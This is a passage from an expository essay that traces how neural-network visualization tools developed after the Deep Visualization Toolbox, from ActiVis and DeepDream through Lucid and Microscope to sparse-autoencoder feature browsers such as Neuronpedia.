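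CogSciUOS's *Deep Learning Toolbox* also has a window showing the input, the network's structure and the activation maps of a selected layer. Its developers aimed to support several software packages so that the viewer wouldn't depend on a single one, as the Deep Visualization Toolbox did on Caffe. The two tools closely resemble each other, but grids of activation maps are too common to establish that the developers took the design from the earlier toolbox.

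### In courses and talks

Some teachers used the program itself. PyData's description of a conference talk on visualization lists the open-source tools to be taught, including "Yosinski's Deep Convolutional Toolbox", a mistake for the toolbox's real name. At Eindhoven, students building a website for visualizing networks put the toolbox's page on their reading list, next to Stanford's course notes and the 2017 article *Feature Visualization*. According to TU Eindhoven's *PRE2019 3 Group10*, their site let users upload pictures and later their own networks. The reading list is evidence that the students knew the toolbox, but their site had users upload a network instead of compiling Caffe.

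Course outlines are weaker evidence. *CS231n • Visualizing and Understanding*, a set of notes for the Stanford course, has headings for activations, the patches that activate a unit most, backpropagation to the pixels, guided backpropagation and gradient ascent. A student who worked through them would recognize nearly every pane of the toolbox. But all these methods existed before the toolbox or independently of it, and the only program named in the headings is Google's DeepDream.

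### What later researchers wanted instead

Researchers often cited the toolbox to explain what they needed that it lacked. Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2017), working at Facebook, cite it in *ACTIVIS* as an example of research aimed at image data, whereas many of the company's networks processed text or tables of numbers. Starting in April 2016, they developed their program, ActiVis, with more than 15 engineers, researchers and data scientists, and added it to the company's machine learning platform.

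The toolbox shows many channels for one picture, while ActiVis shows many units for many inputs. ActiVis uses a table with a column for each unit and a row for each example or group of examples. A darker cell means a stronger activation, averaged over the examples for group rows.

Kahng and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined user, Susan, whose network sorts questions by the type of answer they need. It misclassifies "What is the diameter of a golf ball?" as a request for a description instead of a number. Susan suspects that the words "What is" cause the error, so she groups all the questions that start with them and adds the group as a row. The activations show no clear pattern, which suggests to her that the network hasn't learned to separate the different meanings of "What is". She then trains new versions with other settings.

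A toolbox user would have had to try such examples one by one. For conv5_2, the channel for dog faces and flowers, separate rows for photographs of flowers and dogs would have shown the average response to each. But averages hide differences within a group. If half of the flower photographs activate a unit at 80 and half at 0, the cell shows 40, just as it would if all of them activated it at 40.

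Users tried ActiVis in three one-hour sessions. One data scientist noticed that some units never became active and decided to change her training settings, guessing that this would help. Kahng and colleagues don't report whether the change improved her network.

*In situ TensorView* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2018) calls the toolbox's real-time view "a great step" but objects that it shows only where in a video frame neurons are active, without statistics that would help users understand their network's design. Chen, Guan and colleagues also wanted to watch training as it happened. Their program sends activations and weights from TensorFlow to ParaView, software that physicists and engineers use to display large simulations, and shows which channels respond alike and may be redundant.

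They turned to such software because of the amount of data. The first layer of VGG16 produces 224×224×64 activations, or 3.2 million, for each picture in a training batch. That is 11 times as many as conv1 produces in the toolbox's network. VGG16's first fully connected layer has 25,088×4,096 weights, more than 100 million, and no screen has enough pixels to show them all in a grid. The toolbox could show a whole layer at once partly because it did not display weights and used a network from 2012.

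A third group used the method but not the program. In *Visualization of Feature Evolution During Convolutional Neural Network Training* (2017), Punjabi and Katsaggelos credit Yosinski's group for the formula they use to make optimized images, but wrote their own version for Keras. Instead of applying the four restraints, their version clips pixel values to the normal range and, every four steps, replaces each pixel with the median of the 5×5 pixels around it. Like blur, a median filter removes isolated extreme values, but it preserves edges better.

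Punjabi and Katsaggelos trained a VGG16 network to distinguish tree frogs, flamingos, pool tables and hamburgers, and made pictures of its four output units at several points in training. Starting from random weights, the network reached 93% accuracy, yet the pictures showed little more than green lines for the frog and pink shapes for the flamingo. The same design trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes gave pictures with frog eyes and flamingo necks. They conclude that a network develops features only as complex as its task requires. This fits the explanation that the face channel arose in training because it helped to separate many classes.

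Their other conclusion, that overfitting may lower accuracy by mixing the features of different classes, is less secure. When they started from a network already trained on ImageNet, accuracy rose to 96% and later fell to 93%, and by then frog eyes had appeared in the pictures for other classes. But they tested on 400 photographs, so the drop amounts to about 12 more mistakes, and they judged the mixing by eye from one picture per class. They say the idea needs more testing.

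### DeepDream and the older causes

Much of the interest in optimized images would have existed without the toolbox. On 18 June 2015, four days before the date of the toolbox paper, Google published *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), a blog post about the technique that became famous as DeepDream. *Inceptionism* starts with activation maximization and, like the toolbox paper, reports that it works only with a constraint that makes the picture more natural. The toolbox's repository had existed since April, so neither publication can have inspired the other's main work.

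The post's best-known technique is a different one. It starts from a photograph and strengthens whatever a whole layer has detected in it. A simple way to express this is to maximize

½ Σ_i a_i(x)²

over all the activations a_i of the layer. The derivative of this sum with respect to each activation is the activation itself. A cell at 10 therefore gets ten times as strong a push as a cell at 1, and what the network detected faintly in the photograph becomes more pronounced with every step. If a cloud looks slightly like a bird, a detailed bird eventually appears.

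The pictures show roughly how abstract a layer's features are, since lower layers produce strokes and higher layers produce animals and buildings. They reveal little about any single unit because all the units in the layer contribute to each picture.

The post's most useful example for finding mistakes in training is the dumbbell. When Mordvintsev and colleagues optimized pictures for the class "dumbbell", the dumbbells had muscular arms attached. They suggest that the network may never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. As with the face channel, the network had learned something from the photographs that was not labeled, but here the arm had become part of the class and could cause errors.

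DeepDream attracted far more public attention than the toolbox. A link to the article that neurologic (2015) posted on Hacker News received 797 points and 156 comments. One comment quotes Google's Vincent Vanhoucke, who reported that his colleagues had made giant posters of the pictures. Digital Trends' *Google Inceptionism may be cooler than the real thing* introduced the work to general readers. The toolbox also had some press, such as the Nautilus article about Yosinski's demonstration.

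Specialists had reasons to look at single units before the toolbox appeared. Zeiler and Fergus had shown the top nine image patches for a channel next to their deconv traces, and two of the toolbox's three stored panels follow those figures. Yosinski and colleagues credit them, and also note that Zhou's group had recently found object detectors in networks trained to classify scenes. Zhou's research led to later work on counting such detectors, including Network Dissection.

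Later software often credits sources other than the toolbox. Infocusp's *tf_cnnvis*, a library for TensorFlow, has two methods, one from Zeiler and Fergus and one from DeepDream. In *FlashTorch*, Ogura and Jain (2020) cite two other libraries as their inspiration. They recommend the 2009 paper by Erhan's group for activation maximization, along with *Feature Visualization*. O'Reilly's tutorial *What do computers see?* compares optimizing an image for a neuron to poking a brain with an electrode, but doesn't mention the toolbox.

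The tutorial also uses a different restraint. It optimizes a picture of 64×64 pixels, enlarges it slightly and optimizes it again, repeating this for 20 rounds. The early rounds set the large shapes, because a tiny picture has no room for fine patterns, and the later rounds fill in details. The effect is similar to that of blur, but the tutorial's author could easily have arrived at this method without reading about the toolbox. Someone who optimized images for hidden units after 2015 may have learned how from any of several sources, so the practice alone is poor evidence of the toolbox's influence.

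### From pictures in an article to a page for every unit

Olah and Mordvintsev, who had worked on Google's DeepDream post, wrote *Feature Visualization* with Schubert in 2017. The article's methods became available in Lucid, an open-source library for TensorFlow. Lucid produced better optimized images than the toolbox and made them much easier to generate for a network of the user's choice, but it was meant for programmers and had no live display.

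Others copied its methods in turn. The developer who wrote *Feature visualization in the style of Tensorflow Lucid* on the fast.ai forum had moved them to PyTorch, using only one of the techniques that improve the pictures, small random shifts. The code maximizes a channel's mean activation, for a 13×13 map

(1/169) Σ_u,v a(u,v)

where u and v are the row and column of each cell. Since every cell counts equally, the result usually fills with many copies of the pattern, whereas optimizing a single cell gives one copy of it. Both pictures describe the same filter, but a viewer could mistake the repetition for part of what the channel detects.

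In April 2020, OpenAI put Microscope online, a website with a page for every unit in the important layers of eight vision networks, including AlexNet. A typical page combined an optimized image with photographs that strongly activate the unit, much like the right side of the toolbox's window. This similarity does not prove that Microscope drew on the toolbox, since its pictures came from the Lucid line of work.

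Microscope did not let visitors hold an object in front of a camera, as the toolbox had, but they didn't need to install anything or wait for 40 hours of computation. Each unit also had a permanent address, so an author could link to it and every reader would see the same evidence. Readers who wanted to check what Yosinski's group wrote about conv5_151 had to install the toolbox. A Microscope page could also show other researchers' favourite units among hundreds that nobody had picked.

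In March 2020, Olah and colleagues began the Circuits articles, a series that relied on this kind of page but focused on how units connect. The first article, *Zoom In*, describes a car unit in the network InceptionV1. The unit's filter has positive weights for a window unit in the upper part of the patch it covers and for a wheel unit in the lower part, so it responds most when the windows are above the wheels. The toolbox could show that a car channel was active and trace the activation back to the pixels, but it did not show the weights between named units. Harley's drawing pad did show weights, but for a small network whose units did not need names.

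The series also used more kinds of evidence for each unit. To support the claim that certain units detect curves, the group used optimized images, photographs, and drawn curves at known angles, and checked whether the weights could produce such a detector. With a drawn curve, as with an object in front of the toolbox's camera, the experimenter chooses what the network processes, but can also repeat the test exactly.

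*Zoom In* describes a unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Users of the toolbox had found the same problem in channels that respond to both wheels and faces. A page of pictures for one unit can show that it responds to several different things, but it can't separate those responses.

### Learned combinations replace single units

Separating them requires a different object to put on the page. Suppose unit A responds to both faces and wheels, and unit B only to wheels. If a wheel raises both activations equally, we can define two new quantities:

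wheel = max(0, B)

face = max(0, A − B)

A photograph of a wheel might give A = 3 and B = 3, so wheel = 3 and face = 0. A photograph of a face might give A = 3 and B = 0, so wheel = 0 and face = 3. Someone who looked only at A would see the same activation both times. The two new quantities contain all the information in A and B, since their sum is A and the wheel value is B.

In a real network nobody knows the right combinations in advance, so researchers train a small additional network, a sparse autoencoder, to find them. It converts a layer's activations x into a longer list of features f and then tries to reconstruct x from them:

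f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

W and D are tables of weights, and b and c are lists of constants. Training reduces

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

where the first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction and the second penalizes features for being active. To keep the second term from being small merely because f is small, the method also limits the size of the weights in D. The result describes each input with a few active features from a long list, in the hope that each has a single meaning. λ sets the balance, and if it is too large the features leave out much of what the layer contains.

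Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) applied this method to a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model and obtained more than 4,000 features. The team, which again included Olah, published a browser with an entry for each feature. Each entry shows the text examples that activate the feature most strongly, along with examples from several other activation levels. This range should help visitors judge moderate responses, which people had found difficult when shown photographs that produced extreme activations.

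Neuronpedia, a public website from the same year, has pages for individual features from many language models. It shows passages of text with individual words shaded, instead of the toolbox's photographs and activation maps with bright cells. A page usually includes a histogram of the feature's activations and a short description, often written by another language model. The description saves time, but visitors see a name for the feature before they have looked at the evidence, whereas toolbox users had to come up with their own.

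Visitors to Neuronpedia can also type their own text and see how strongly a feature responds to each word. Someone who suspects that a supposed feature for Paris responds to any capital city can type "Rome" and check. Of everything on these later pages, this is closest to the toolbox's camera. The two serve a similar purpose, but I know of no statement that the toolbox influenced Neuronpedia.

| | The toolbox | Microscope | Neuronpedia |
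|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of a page or panel | One unit | One unit | Usually a learned combination |
| Strongest examples | Nine image patches | Photographs | Text passages |
| Optimized input | Nine images | Images | Usually none |
| User's own input | Camera or image files | None | Typed text |
| Where it runs | User's computer | Website | Website |

### Maintenance and live cameras in 2026

Development of the older vision tools has mostly stopped. The last update to keras-vis, one of the libraries that inspired FlashTorch, was in February 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms' *keras-vis* entry. Like the toolbox, it was popular, with 2,989 stars, but its development stopped. Its counterpart for newer versions of Keras, tf-keras-vis, has only 329 stars but has had 30 releases, and it was last changed around the beginning of 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms' *tf-keras-vis* entry. It can still produce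 optimized images, but most of its methods highlight the parts of a picture that influenced a prediction.

In 2025 Neuronpedia's developers released its code and added diagrams of how a language model's features affect one another. The site then had both pages for individual features and the kind of connections that the Circuits articles had studied.

Neither tf-keras-vis nor Neuronpedia has a live camera view. The toolbox and visbox do, and their code is still available, but both depend on software from the mid-2010s. Speed is no longer a good reason to leave the feature out, since visbox reached 20 frames a second on a laptop's graphics card with a network more than twice as large as the toolbox's. A basic viewer is also easy to program, because it needs only a forward pass for each frame and a grid of grey tiles. Supplying the stored panels for a modern network would be harder, especially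 if they have to describe thousands of learned combinations instead of 256 channels.
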